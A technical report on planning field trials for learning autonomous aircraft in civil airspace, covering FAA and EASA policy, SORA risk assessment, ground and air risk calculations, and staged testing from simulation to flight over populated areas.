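# Field testing of learning autonomous aircraft in civil airspace: test design, evidence and limits

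## What a learning aircraft is and what a field trial tests

A learning autonomous aircraft flies without a pilot's continuous control and gets part of its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's rules. The learned part may be small, such as a correction for gusts, or it may include most of the software that interprets the camera images. A field trial is a planned series of outdoor flights with the real aircraft, made to gather evidence about how it will behave in service. Airliners, private pilots, rescue helicopters and delivery drones share civil airspace, so a trial there puts some people at risk who never agreed to take part.

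Flight testers have always assumed, usually without saying so, that the aircraft that lands after the last test flight is the same in every respect that matters as the aircraft customers will get. Machine learning weakens that assumption to a degree that depends on when the learning happens. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from examples. The assumption largely holds if engineers train the network and then freeze it, but it fails if the aircraft adjusts its own parameters as it flies.

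### Learned and learning systems

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, made the distinction between learned and learning systems a guiding principle of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. The roadmap calls a system "learned" if it stays static in the operating environment and "learning" if it keeps changing there. A learned system is trained on the ground, passes a safety assessment and then flies as fixed software. Engineers may record data in service and train a replacement on them, but the replacement needs its own assessment before it flies. Each fixed state of the software and its parameters is a version. A learning system takes its training mechanism into service. It has a learned state, which is the parameter values and memory it holds at a given moment, and an update rule, which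 is the procedure that changes those parameters in response to new data.

The FAA concluded that for learning systems "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance has to address the learning itself. Part of the difficulty is the number of versions. A wind estimator that changes its parameters fifty times a second passes through 90,000 states in a half-hour flight, and nobody can test each one before the aircraft flies on it. Engineers can examine the update rule in advance, including which data it accepts, how far and how fast it can change the parameters, and how it handles a faulty sensor reading. The FAA identified the operating environment and the learning process as two possible targets for assurance, and classed learning systems as a research topic. It is concerned that a system may adapt in a way that degrades performance, or learn something false or specific to one situation.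 It added that new regulations may be needed, possibly in the form of active monitoring or recurrent certification.

Engineers often use "offline" and "online" learning for roughly the same distinction. The FAA avoided those words because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet. A better reason to avoid them is that online learning can also produce a learned system. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, defines online learning as incremental training on one example after another. Engineers can train a network that way in a laboratory and then freeze it.

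People remain responsible under either arrangement. The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer accountable unless the law assigns the duty to someone else. For a learning system, they are therefore also accountable for behaviour it learns after the aircraft leaves the factory.

The FAA planned to update its roadmap periodically but appears not to have published a second version by October 2026. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 comparison of American and European policy by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, still relied on Version I. In that version, the FAA gave learning systems a low priority. It suggested that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, expected learning systems to stay at a "discovery" level of readiness for more than three years, and set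 no dated milestone specifically for them. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, last updated two days after the signing, the agency adds that traditional design assurance cannot assure systems that keep improving during their operating life.

Europe is no further along on this point. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept only offline supervised learning (training on labelled examples before use) and will keep machine learning out of components at the two most demanding assurance levels. ED-324, an international standard for machine learning in aircraft, was still in development when EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EUROCAE's *WG 114* page, which covers the working group on AI, gives a target date of June 2027 for a companion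 report on reinforcement learning (improvement through trial and reward). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. A team that wants to fly a learning aircraft today therefore has no generally accepted standard for what its trial must show and has to build the argument itself.

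### Three rates of change

Retraining on the ground between releases is the slowest kind of change. For example, Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs far more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins chose a function of low criticality, kept the pilot in the loop, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the rules for this one project. If Collins retrained the network on newer data, it would produce a new version and could keep the old one in service until the new one had passed. Agogino and colleagues describe the same cycle more generally, with one static model replacing another after a set period of use or number of operations.

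Updates can also be made more quickly, between flights. For example, an aircraft might inspect the same power line every morning. After each landing, a computer at the depot refits the model that predicts battery use along the route, and the aircraft takes off the next day with the new numbers. If an engineer, or an automatic test with the authority to reject the update, assesses those numbers before take-off, the aircraft is a learned system with a very short release cycle. If the numbers go straight into the aircraft, it is a learning system, even though the model does not change during flight. The FAA has noted that the need to assure every update limits how often a designer can issue one. Nightly updates leave too little time for a field trial of each one.

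The fastest change happens during the flight. A small aircraft with a chipped propeller might re-estimate within seconds how much thrust each motor gives and redistribute the load among them. The speed of this change matters less to the tester than whether the aircraft keeps what it has learned after it lands. If it resets to the same starting parameters before every take-off, each flight begins from the same state and follows the same update rule, so the tester can repeat the procedure as often as the budget allows. If the aircraft carries its learned state forward, each flight starts from a slightly different state.

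### A delivery aircraft and the air around it

The running example in this report is a hypothetical but ordinary delivery aircraft. It is electric, weighs about ten kilograms, and carries parcels from a depot at the edge of a town to gardens up to eight kilometres away, flying at a height of about sixty metres. Two of its functions use machine learning. The obstacle detector is a neural network that marks wires, branches and cranes in the camera image. Engineers train it on the ground, and it stays fixed between releases. The wind compensation adapts in flight. It predicts the force the wind is about to exert, and the flight controller tilts the aircraft against that force in advance. Motion sensors then measure the prediction error, and the update rule adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After landing, the aircraft keeps those parameters for its next flight.

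The FAA regards small uncrewed aircraft as ideal for gaining early experience with machine learning, because the harm they can do is limited. Aviation uses five design assurance levels to grade how much rigour a function needs, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). The FAA suggested that level D may be enough for small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

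Controlled airspace surrounds busy airports and includes the altitudes at which airliners cruise. Air traffic controllers there issue clearances and keep some or all of the aircraft apart. In uncontrolled airspace, controllers don't do this, and pilots avoid each other by looking out of the window and following right-of-way rules. The delivery aircraft would spend much of its time there, alongside crop sprayers, helicopters and paragliders, some of which don't broadcast their position.

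Eight kilometres is too far for the remote pilot to see a ten-kilogram aircraft, so most of each delivery is flown beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The pilot cannot watch for other traffic or see the aircraft wobbling, and gets all information about the flight by radio. The aircraft therefore needs a detect and avoid function to find other aircraft and keep clear of them. This function must detect the other aircraft (from a radio broadcast, or with a camera or radar if there is none), estimate its track, judge whether the two paths will come too close, and manoeuvre in time. Obstacle detection is a separate function, which in the example deals with things attached to the ground. Machine learning also contributes to collision avoidance on larger aircraft. The FAA says it produced the risk models in ACAS X, the successor to the standard airborne collision avoidance system.

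Two kinds of harm dominate. Air risk is the risk that the aircraft collides with another aircraft. It grows with the amount of traffic nearby and with the share of close encounters that detect and avoid fails to resolve. Ground risk is the risk that the aircraft injures people on the ground, and a rough model of it needs only three factors:

$$\text{injuries per flight hour} \approx \lambda \times N \times p$$

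Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which the aircraft comes down out of control, $N$ is the average number of people in the patch of ground it hits, and $p$ is the chance that a person there is injured. With illustrative values of one crash in 10,000 hours, 0.01 people in the patch and an even chance of injury, the result is one injury in two million flight hours. Over farmland with a hundredth as many people, the same crash rate gives one injury in 200 million flight hours.

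The factor $\lambda$ is a failure rate, the expected number of failures of a defined kind per flight hour. The definition matters because brushing a twig and falling on a playground have very different rates. A failure rate is also specific to an operating domain, which is the set of places, weather, traffic and aircraft conditions in which the designer intends the system to work, together with how often each occurs.

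### Monday's aircraft and Friday's

Write $\theta$ for the learned state, $w_c$ for the share of flying time that the aircraft spends in condition $c$, and $\lambda_c(\theta)$ for the failure rate in that condition. The failure rate over the whole operating domain is then

$$\lambda(\theta) = \sum_c w_c \, \lambda_c(\theta)$$

A learned system's state $\theta$ is fixed until the next release, so every flight hour in a trial adds evidence about the same quantity, such as the system's failure rate. A learning system uses an update rule $U$ to turn each flight's data $d_k$ into a new state, $\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, d_k)$, so that quantity can change during the trial.

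Suppose the delivery aircraft flies well on Monday, when there is some wind, and the next three days are still. The aircraft encounters almost no gusts from Tuesday to Thursday, so the update rule reduces the wind compensation to suit calm air. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is natural for a system that learns from the most recent conditions.

| Failures per 10,000 flight hours | Calm air (80% of hours) | Gusty air (20% of hours) | Whole operating domain |
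|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's learned state | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Friday's learned state | 0.5 | 12.0 | 2.8 |

The midweek flight logs would look encouraging because the aircraft held its path better each day in the conditions it was flying in. But its failure rate over the whole operating domain had nearly doubled. If Friday is gusty, neither Monday's result nor Thursday's is a reliable guide to how the aircraft will perform.

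If the company releases a new version of the obstacle detector on Wednesday, Friday's aircraft differs from Monday's in a second way, but engineers know the date of that change and can assess it separately. The detector can also get worse while its own parameters stay fixed, because the learning wind compensation can change its inputs. When the compensation changes how far the aircraft tilts, the camera angle changes too, and the detector receives images that its training set may have hardly covered.

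Some of Monday's evidence still holds on Friday because the airframe, motors, radio and update rule are the same. But Monday's flights directly measured only one learned state and gave a single example of what the update rule does with a day's data. The tester could get a clean result by freezing the wind compensation for the length of the trial, but nobody intends to operate the aircraft that way.

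### What flight adds to simulation and ground tests

Before ordinary avionics software first flies, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and check that their tests exercise all of it. Neither check works well for a neural network. The FAA points out that nobody can trace thousands of weights to higher-level requirements, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can exercise every neuron, so full coverage is almost meaningless. More of the evidence must therefore come from observing what the system does, first in simulation and on the bench, then in the air.

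A simulator can run a million deliveries over a weekend, but it includes only the conditions its builders thought to put in. A real flight adds others, such as low sun in the lens, rain on the lens cover, vibration that blurs the image and turbulence from a warehouse roof. The radio link may fade behind buildings, people may walk towards the parcel, and a helicopter pilot may turn unexpectedly. Military & Aerospace Electronics, in *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the conditions that may influence a model's behaviour. Flight also tests the software on the aircraft's own small processor. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a model trained with powerful computers on the ground may behave slightly differently there, although a bench test with the same processor can catch much of that. Unlike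 an ordinary flight test, a trial of a learning system also changes the aircraft under test, because the trial's data feed the update rule.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in meetings with industry, has described six characteristics of a trained model that it expects applicants to turn into requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. A field trial can measure errors in service and reveal situations that the training data lacked. Sensitivity is easier to study on the bench, where an engineer can alter an image one pixel at a time. All six characteristics describe a model that has finished training, so it is unclear how to apply them to one that is still learning.

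A trial may have to support any of several claims, and they differ a good deal in how much flying they need:

- The aircraft does its job in stated conditions, for instance holding its path to within two metres in winds up to ten metres per second. A few dozen well-chosen flights may go a long way.
- The simulator is accurate. Here the tester compares predicted with measured behaviour, and a good match lends weight to simulated flights that nobody could afford to make for real.
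- The protection works: when the system under test goes wrong, a safety pilot or an automatic backup takes control in time.
- A new version is no worse than the one it replaces.
- The failure rate lies below a stated figure. For rare failures this is very demanding. An aircraft that crashes once in 10,000 hours has only about one chance in twenty of doing so during a 500-hour trial, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is any better than that.
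- The update rule will keep every learned state it produces within safe limits. Flights show the states that the aircraft has already passed through. The claim is about the ones it has yet to reach, and it needs an argument about the rule itself as well as flight hours.

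## Setting the safety claim and getting permission to fly

A flight trial cannot test the claim that the delivery aircraft is "safe enough" to fly over the town, because no result would clearly contradict it. A testable claim specifies the failure, how often it may occur, the operating domain, the confidence required, and the version or update rule it covers. The team should fix all five before the first flight used as evidence, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide that an awkward landing was not a failure.

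| Part of the claim | Example for the delivery aircraft |
|---|---|
| Failure | Any loss of control, including an unplanned parachute opening |
| Operating domain | Depot to gardens within 8 km, at about 60 m, in winds up to 10 m/s, with gusty air for 20% of flying hours |
| Permitted rate | Less than once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Version or update rule | Obstacle detector version 4; wind compensation under update rule 2 |

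Failure in this example means loss of control, which covers more than crashes. The definition follows EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which European drone operators use to assess risk. EASA treats control as lost once the outcome depends mostly on luck, or once no contingency procedure can handle the situation. That includes leaving the planned airspace and an unplanned emergency termination of the flight inside it. A parachute that opens unexpectedly and sets the aircraft down on an empty lawn therefore counts as a failure, although nobody was in danger.

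A confidence of 95% means that if the aircraft's true failure rate were higher than the claim permits, the aircraft would have at most a 5% chance of passing the trial. It doesn't mean that the aircraft has a 95% chance of being safe.

For the obstacle detector, the last row is simple. The claim covers version 4, and version 5 needs a new one. The wind compensation changes after every flight, so the team has to choose between a claim about the average learned state and a claim about every learned state. With $r$ as the permitted rate and $K$ as the number of flights, the two claims are

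$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda(\theta_k)\le r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{k\le K}\lambda(\theta_k)\le r$$

Monday's aircraft in the earlier example had 1.6 failures per 10,000 hours and Friday's had 2.8. If the limit were 2.5, their average of 2.2 would pass, but people under Friday's flights would face a risk above the limit. A claim that every state meets the limit would protect them, but it rests mostly on an argument about the update rule, because the aircraft doesn't stay in any one state long enough to measure that state's failure rate. Flight hours can support a claim about the average, provided future weather resembles the weather in the trial.

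### From deaths per hour to a permitted failure rate

The permitted failure rate should be based on the harm a failure can do. The rough model of ground risk given earlier used the number of people in the patch of ground the aircraft hits. A population map gives people per square metre, so the calculation also needs the area of the patch.

In one flight hour the aircraft comes down out of control $\lambda$ times on average. Each time it strikes an area of $A$ square metres, which contains $\rho A$ people on average if $\rho$ is the number of people per square metre. A fraction $p$ of the people struck die. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is therefore

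$$R = \lambda \times \rho \times A \times p$$

Take 0.001 failures an hour, 1,000 people per square kilometre, an area of 10 square metres and a 10% chance of death. A square kilometre has a million square metres, so the density is 0.001 people per square metre:

$$R = 0.001 \times 0.001 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$$

That is one death per million flight hours, which is also the limit that EASA sets for people on the ground who have no part in the operation. To find the permitted failure rate for a target $T$, turn the formula round:

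$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{T}{\rho A p}$$

If the aircraft moves to a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, the permitted rate falls to one failure in 10,000 hours. An aircraft that still failed once in 1,000 hours would kill, on average, one person per 100,000 hours there.

The area and the chance of death deserve as much attention as the failure rate. A 10% chance of death suits a much smaller aircraft than the one in the example. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) gives an 8–10% chance for a 1.1-kilogram drone falling from 20 metres. A ten-kilogram aircraft falling from 60 metres would strike with many times that energy.

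EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives default critical areas of 6.5 square metres for aircraft up to one metre across and 65 square metres for those up to three metres. In a 2023 draft of the guidelines, EASA defined the critical area as the area in which a person would be expected to die, so the figure already includes the chance of death and $p$ should be 1.

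An operator may calculate a smaller area than the default. Suppose that the delivery aircraft is a multirotor two metres across with a top speed of 25 metres per second. From 60 metres it would hit the ground at an angle steeper than 60 degrees, so EASA allows the operator to treat the area as a circle enlarged by a safety factor. The radius is half the aircraft's width plus 0.3 metres for the person, and the factor is 2.3 for an impact of this energy:

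$$A = 2.3 \times \pi \times 1.3^2 \approx 12 \text{ m}^2$$

This is close to the 10 square metres in the worked example, but now everyone inside that area is assumed to die, and the permitted failure rate is very different.

| Assumptions | 1,000 people per km² | 10,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m², 10% chance of death | One failure in 1,000 hours | One failure in 10,000 hours |
| 12 m², certain death | One failure in 12,000 hours | One failure in 120,000 hours |

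The rates in both rows are based on everyone being outdoors. If roofs protect nine in ten people, the permitted rates rise tenfold, but that assumption fails on a warm Saturday when many people are in their gardens. To account for this, the Seoul analysis estimated the sheltered share of each location from building data and used the number of people present at each hour.

The same analysis took its failure rate from earlier work on other aircraft. The rate was about 30 per million flight hours, roughly 33 times lower than one per 1,000 hours. Using a rate from other aircraft may be reasonable for motors and batteries, but it is hardly evidence of how often a newly trained obstacle detector will fail.

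A target per flight hour also does not limit the total harm. A hundred delivery aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would together fly a million hours in ten years. If they only just met the target, we would expect them to cause one death in that time, and a fleet of ten thousand to cause ten a year.

### The same calculation for collisions

Air risk is the rate at which other aircraft come close enough to be a threat, multiplied by the share of those encounters that the detect-and-avoid system fails to resolve and by the chance that an unresolved encounter ends in a collision. EASA's limit is one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours for flights mainly in uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion flight hours for flights mainly in controlled airspace.

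Suppose that the delivery aircraft has one threatening encounter per 1,000 hours, and that one in a hundred unresolved encounters ends in a collision. With these invented values, detect and avoid would have to resolve 99 out of 100 encounters to meet the limit for uncontrolled airspace. A 500-hour trial would probably include no threatening encounters, so it would provide almost no evidence about that figure unless the team arranged some.

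### The Specific Operations Risk Assessment

Few operators make these calculations from scratch. Most authorities outside the United States that have a method for this kind of flight use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) or a national version of it. The method comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking of Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) is edition 2.5, which replaced the January 2019 edition in May 2024. One of the drafting group's two leaders came from industry (Wing, a drone delivery company) and the other from the Swiss regulator.

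EASA adopted SORA 2.5, with changes, in its September 2025 edition. The adopted version is an "acceptable means of compliance", a method that the regulator accepts in advance but doesn't require. Britain has its own version with the same standing, described in the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

SORA applies to the middle of Europe's three categories of drone operation, between low-risk flights that need no authorisation and operations that need full certification. EASA sets out ten steps. Here they are with the delivery aircraft as the example:

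1. The operator describes the flights, the aircraft, the crew and the procedures. It draws a volume for normal flight and surrounds it with a contingency volume, from which the aircraft should still be able to return or land safely. Around that lies a buffer on the ground. The usual starting point is a buffer at least as wide as the aircraft is high, so at least 60 metres here.
2. The operator finds the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, using the aircraft's size and top speed and the highest population density under the volume and buffer. For a two-metre aircraft over suburbs with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the class is 6.
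3. The operator may lower the class with mitigations. Each point stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. If roofs shelter most people below, the delivery aircraft drops to 5, and a parachute with adequate supporting evidence could bring it to 4.
4. The operator finds the air risk class, from a (almost no crewed traffic) to d (frequent encounters). Low flight over a town in uncontrolled airspace would normally start at c.
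5. The operator may lower that class too, for instance by flying only at certain times or within certain boundaries. Assume that the authority accepts b.
6. The air risk class sets the demands on detect and avoid, which are low for b, medium for c and high for d. For class b below 500 feet, EASA expects most avoidance manoeuvres to be a rapid descent. Over a town, that takes the aircraft down towards the wires and trees that its obstacle detector has to find.
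7. A table combines ground and air risk into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. Ground class 4 with air class b gives SAIL III. With air class c it would be SAIL IV.
8. The operator works out how reliably the aircraft must stay inside its volume, given who lives nearby. "Nearby" means the distance that the aircraft covers in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of five kilometres. At SAIL III, with ordinary suburbs around and no crowd of more than 40,000 within a kilometre, the lowest containment level is enough. The operator can meet it by showing that the aircraft leaves the volume less than once in 1,000 hours, or that no probable single failure would make it leave.
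9. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, the radio link, crew training, weather limits and so on. A measure gets the lower of two grades, one for how well it reduces the risk and one for how well the evidence supports it.
10. The operator puts the argument and the evidence together in one portfolio for the authority.

EASA says that the SAIL is not quantitative, but its figures imply a failure rate for the lower levels. To use flight testing as evidence, an operator needs at least 30 failure-free hours at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III, which corresponds to one loss of control in 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the register of Estonia's transport administration, explicitly gives the failure rate as $10^{-\text{SAIL}}$ per hour.

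The earlier formula gives nearly the same answer for the delivery aircraft. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, and assuming that a crash kills everyone within an area of 12 square metres, it permits one failure in about 60,000 hours. Sheltering and the parachute each increase the permitted failure rate about tenfold, which together brings it to one in 600 hours. SAIL III requires one in 1,000 hours, the rate used in the example claim.

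Moving from SAIL III to SAIL IV adds a lot of work. At SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design meets the objectives. At SAIL IV, EASA must issue a design verification report, and it does not consider failure-free flight hours a feasible method at that level. The decision in step 5 about how much traffic flies over the town can therefore affect the team's workload more than anything about the aircraft.

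Operators can also use SORA to gain access to more densely populated areas. In EASA's example, an operator with a SAIL II authorisation flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the authority could allow flights at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Under the formula, ten times the population density requires a tenth of the failure rate. The operator must also show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them. This is hard to show for an obstacle detector, because suburbs contain washing lines, scaffolding and trampolines that farmland mostly lacks. Flight hours over farmland are therefore much weaker evidence about the detector than about the motors, for which they are good evidence.

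Operators have complained that the current edition is stricter. In *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025) found that the starting ground risk class tends to be higher than before. For an aircraft of this size flying BVLOS, it rises from 4 to 5 over lightly populated residential areas and stays at 6 over denser suburbs. They expect existing BVLOS businesses to have difficulties and want the old edition to remain available for a few years. All three worked for companies in the drone business and so had an interest in the outcome, but the class numbers are easy to check against the two tables.

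SORA also does not yet cover collisions between two drones, which could matter if several delivery companies serve the same town.

### Where learning fits in the European rules

Nothing in the titles of SORA's 17 objectives concerns machine learning, and three parts of the method fit a learning system badly.

The operator has to base the size of the flight volume partly on how accurately the aircraft holds its path. The learned wind compensation affects that accuracy, so adapting to a week of calm weather could make the aircraft stray further in the next gust than the application assumed. A cautious operator would size the volume for the worst learned state it can justify.

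Failure analysis can also miss problems caused by learning. In its requirements for the highest containment level, EASA defines a failure as an event after which a component can no longer function as intended, and the definition excludes errors. If wind compensation adapts too far to still air, no component has broken, so an analysis of single component failures could easily miss the problem. A limit on how often the aircraft leaves its volume would cover any exits this causes.

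An operator who relies on the designer's test hours needs the designer to confirm that any difference from the tested configuration does not invalidate the results. If the learned parameters are part of the configuration, the delivery aircraft differs from the tested one after its first flight. The team should therefore agree with the authority at the start whether the authorisation covers a fixed set of parameters or an update rule with limits on what it can change. EASA recommends making contact early, after step 9 at the latest, so that both sides agree on the requirements before the operator collects the evidence.

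EASA is writing separate rules for AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers the assurance of systems built from data, how people work with them, and ethical assessment. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this framework to the rules for particular fields of aviation, but its publication is unconfirmed.

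EASA's guidance has so far covered only offline learning, so it applies to the obstacle detector but not to the wind compensation. The team can use SORA to determine how low the failure rate must be, but there is no agreed European method for showing that an aircraft will stay below that rate while it continues to learn.

### Routes to permission in the United States

The FAA has no single equivalent of SORA for drone trials. Part 107, its rule for drones lighter than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), requires the crew to keep the aircraft in sight. The FAA can waive that requirement for a particular operation if the applicant shows the flights will be safe. The FAA does not grant this waiver for carrying other people's goods for payment. The delivery company could use a waiver to fly its own dummy parcels BVLOS, but not to start a paid service.

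An experimental certificate allows a developer to conduct research and development flights with an aircraft whose design has not been approved, within operating limits that the FAA sets. This suits early trials of a design that is still changing, but again it excludes paid deliveries. For those, companies have relied on an air carrier certificate together with exemptions, in which the FAA releases an operator from specific rules on stated conditions. Under all of these arrangements the FAA approves a described operation, so the applicant must explain what the software may change by itself.

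Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case work with a standing rule for BVLOS flight. The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025, after missing a September 2024 deadline. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), the proposal includes requirements for remote identification, detect and avoid, and operator certification. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA sent the final rule on 10 July 2026 to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The text was not public then. AVweb reported that the rule was still under review as its 7 December 2026 legal deadline approached.

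The most disputed part concerns who gives way. Drones flying under Part 108 would have the right of way over crewed aircraft by default. Crowell & Moring list four exceptions, in which the drone would have to yield:

- The crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, either by ADS-B Out (the standard radio system for this) or by another approved device.
- The encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports.
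- The crewed aircraft is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The drone is over an area in the highest of the FAA's population categories.

A helicopter that sprays crops without broadcasting its position would therefore have to keep clear of the delivery aircraft. The proposal drew nearly 3,100 public comments (Huber, 2025, *Part 108*), and the FAA said that more than half dealt with right of way. Many commenters objected that the rules would vary from place to place and confuse pilots. Others questioned whether crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. The second objection is strong because a pilot has little chance of seeing a two-metre aircraft against a field in time to avoid it.

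The FAA reopened the comment period until 11 February 2026 to get more information on devices that make aircraft electronically visible, including portable ones for aircraft without ADS-B Out, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, AVweb reported.

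A new right-of-way rule would affect who is at fault in a collision more than how likely one is. If a helicopter pilot cannot see the drone, avoiding a collision still depends on the drone detecting the helicopter. The team should therefore keep its operating domain open to aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and count every encounter with them, even when the other pilot had to give way.

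## Moving from simulation to flight near people and traffic

The team should test the delivery aircraft over the town last, after flying it in places where a failure would do less harm. Test pilots call this a build-up. The team adds hazards a few at a time, and before each step it writes down the result that would justify moving to the next one, a condition called a gate.

The table gives six stages for the delivery aircraft. The figures in the last column are illustrative, except for the 3,000 hours, which come from EASA's example of an operator moving to denser areas.

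| Stage | New hazard | Question | Gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing physical, but an unrealistic model can hide faults | In which conditions does the software lose control? | At most 1 loss of control in 10,000 deliveries sampled from the operating domain |
| Real hardware with simulated inputs | Batteries and motors on a bench | Does the software keep up on the aircraft's own computer? | No late command in 100 hours, and the planned response to every injected fault |
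| Netted or tethered flight | Spinning propellers near the crew | Does the aircraft move as the simulator predicts? | Path error within 20% of the prediction at each speed, over 50 flights |
| Closed range | A fly-away at full speed and height, in real wind | Do the protections keep the aircraft inside its volume? | 200 flights without leaving the volume, some with deliberate faults |
| Sparsely populated land | Bystanders and unexpected aircraft, out of the pilot's sight | Does the whole operation work in ordinary use? | 3,000 hours without loss of control, and a review of the hazards the town would add |
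| Populated areas or controlled airspace | More people below, or airliners and controllers' instructions | Does performance hold where the service will run? | For regular service: the full safety claim, met on a few fixed routes |

The middle gates catch gross faults but often miss rare ones. On the range, 200 flights of 15 minutes each total 50 hours. An aircraft that loses control once every 100 hours on average has about a 60% chance of completing those flights without losing control. Safety in the next stage therefore depends mainly on flying over few people.

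A team should not start flying over towns and through controlled airspace at the same time, even though the table lists them in the same row. A route past an airport may cross empty fields and still require the aircraft to obey a controller within seconds. If the first flight is both over a town and in controlled airspace, the crew has to deal with unfamiliar ground and air risks together.

A learning system also keeps adapting during the build-up flights. After fifty flights inside a netted hall, its wind compensation would be adapted to still air when the aircraft first flew at a windy outdoor range. The criteria for entering each stage should therefore specify the learned state in which the aircraft starts. The team could restore a saved state before the first outdoor flight, or let the aircraft adapt in light wind before it meets gusts.

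### What each stage reveals

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for spacecraft, with conditions for advancing from one stage to the next. Engineers start with a simple simulator, which needs little enough computing that they can run it many thousands of times to search for failures. They then use a more detailed simulator that includes effects such as an actuator reaching its limit, and check it against data from real vehicles. Next, the software runs on the flight processor, and then on a bench with real sensors and actuators while another computer simulates the vehicle's motion. The framework is more useful for these ground stages than for the later ones, because spacecraft don't fly over people's homes.

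At every stage, they want the simulated world to respond to the software's commands. An engineer can replay recorded images on the flight processor to check its timing, but a wrong turn doesn't change the images that follow, so a replay can hide errors. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a neural network to steer a small simulated drone through forests by imitating an expert program. On recorded flights, the network's speed commands typically differed from the expert's by only 0.02 metres per second, but when it flew the drone itself, it failed all 60 missions. The expert's command hardly changed from one moment to the next, so the network had learned to repeat its own last command and almost ignored the camera.

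Real flight then reveals what the simulator left out or got wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports on a small interceptor aircraft that learned in simulation to fly at a target. Each simulated run ended when the aircraft reached the target, but real flights continued past that point. In three of six flights at a stationary virtual target, the aircraft passed through it and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back in view. A delivery simulator that stops when the parcel touches the lawn would have the same defect, because the aircraft would never have practised climbing away without the parcel's weight. The interceptor had also trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in earlier flights it received data only 10 to 20 times a second.

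The virtual target helped isolate faults in the controller. When the aircraft missed a real target, the fault could lie in the controller or in the camera system that located the target. The virtual target existed only in software, which ruled out the camera system as the cause. The delivery team could use the same method on its range, first sending the aircraft the track of an imaginary helicopter to test the avoidance manoeuvre, and later using a real helicopter to test detection.

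The drop in performance from simulator to flight varies widely. In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023), only 13 of 25 real forest flights avoided hitting a tree, and the drone flew noticeably less efficiently than in simulation. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller trained entirely in simulation on a 0.7-kilogram drone successfully flew a real drone weighing more than 7 kilograms outdoors. This is strong evidence that simulated training can transfer to real flight, but it doesn't show how often the transfer will fail.

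### Choosing test points

A test point is one planned combination of condition and manoeuvre, such as approaching a garden with a wire across it in a crosswind of eight metres per second. Teams can choose test points in several ways, and the method determines which conclusions the results can support.

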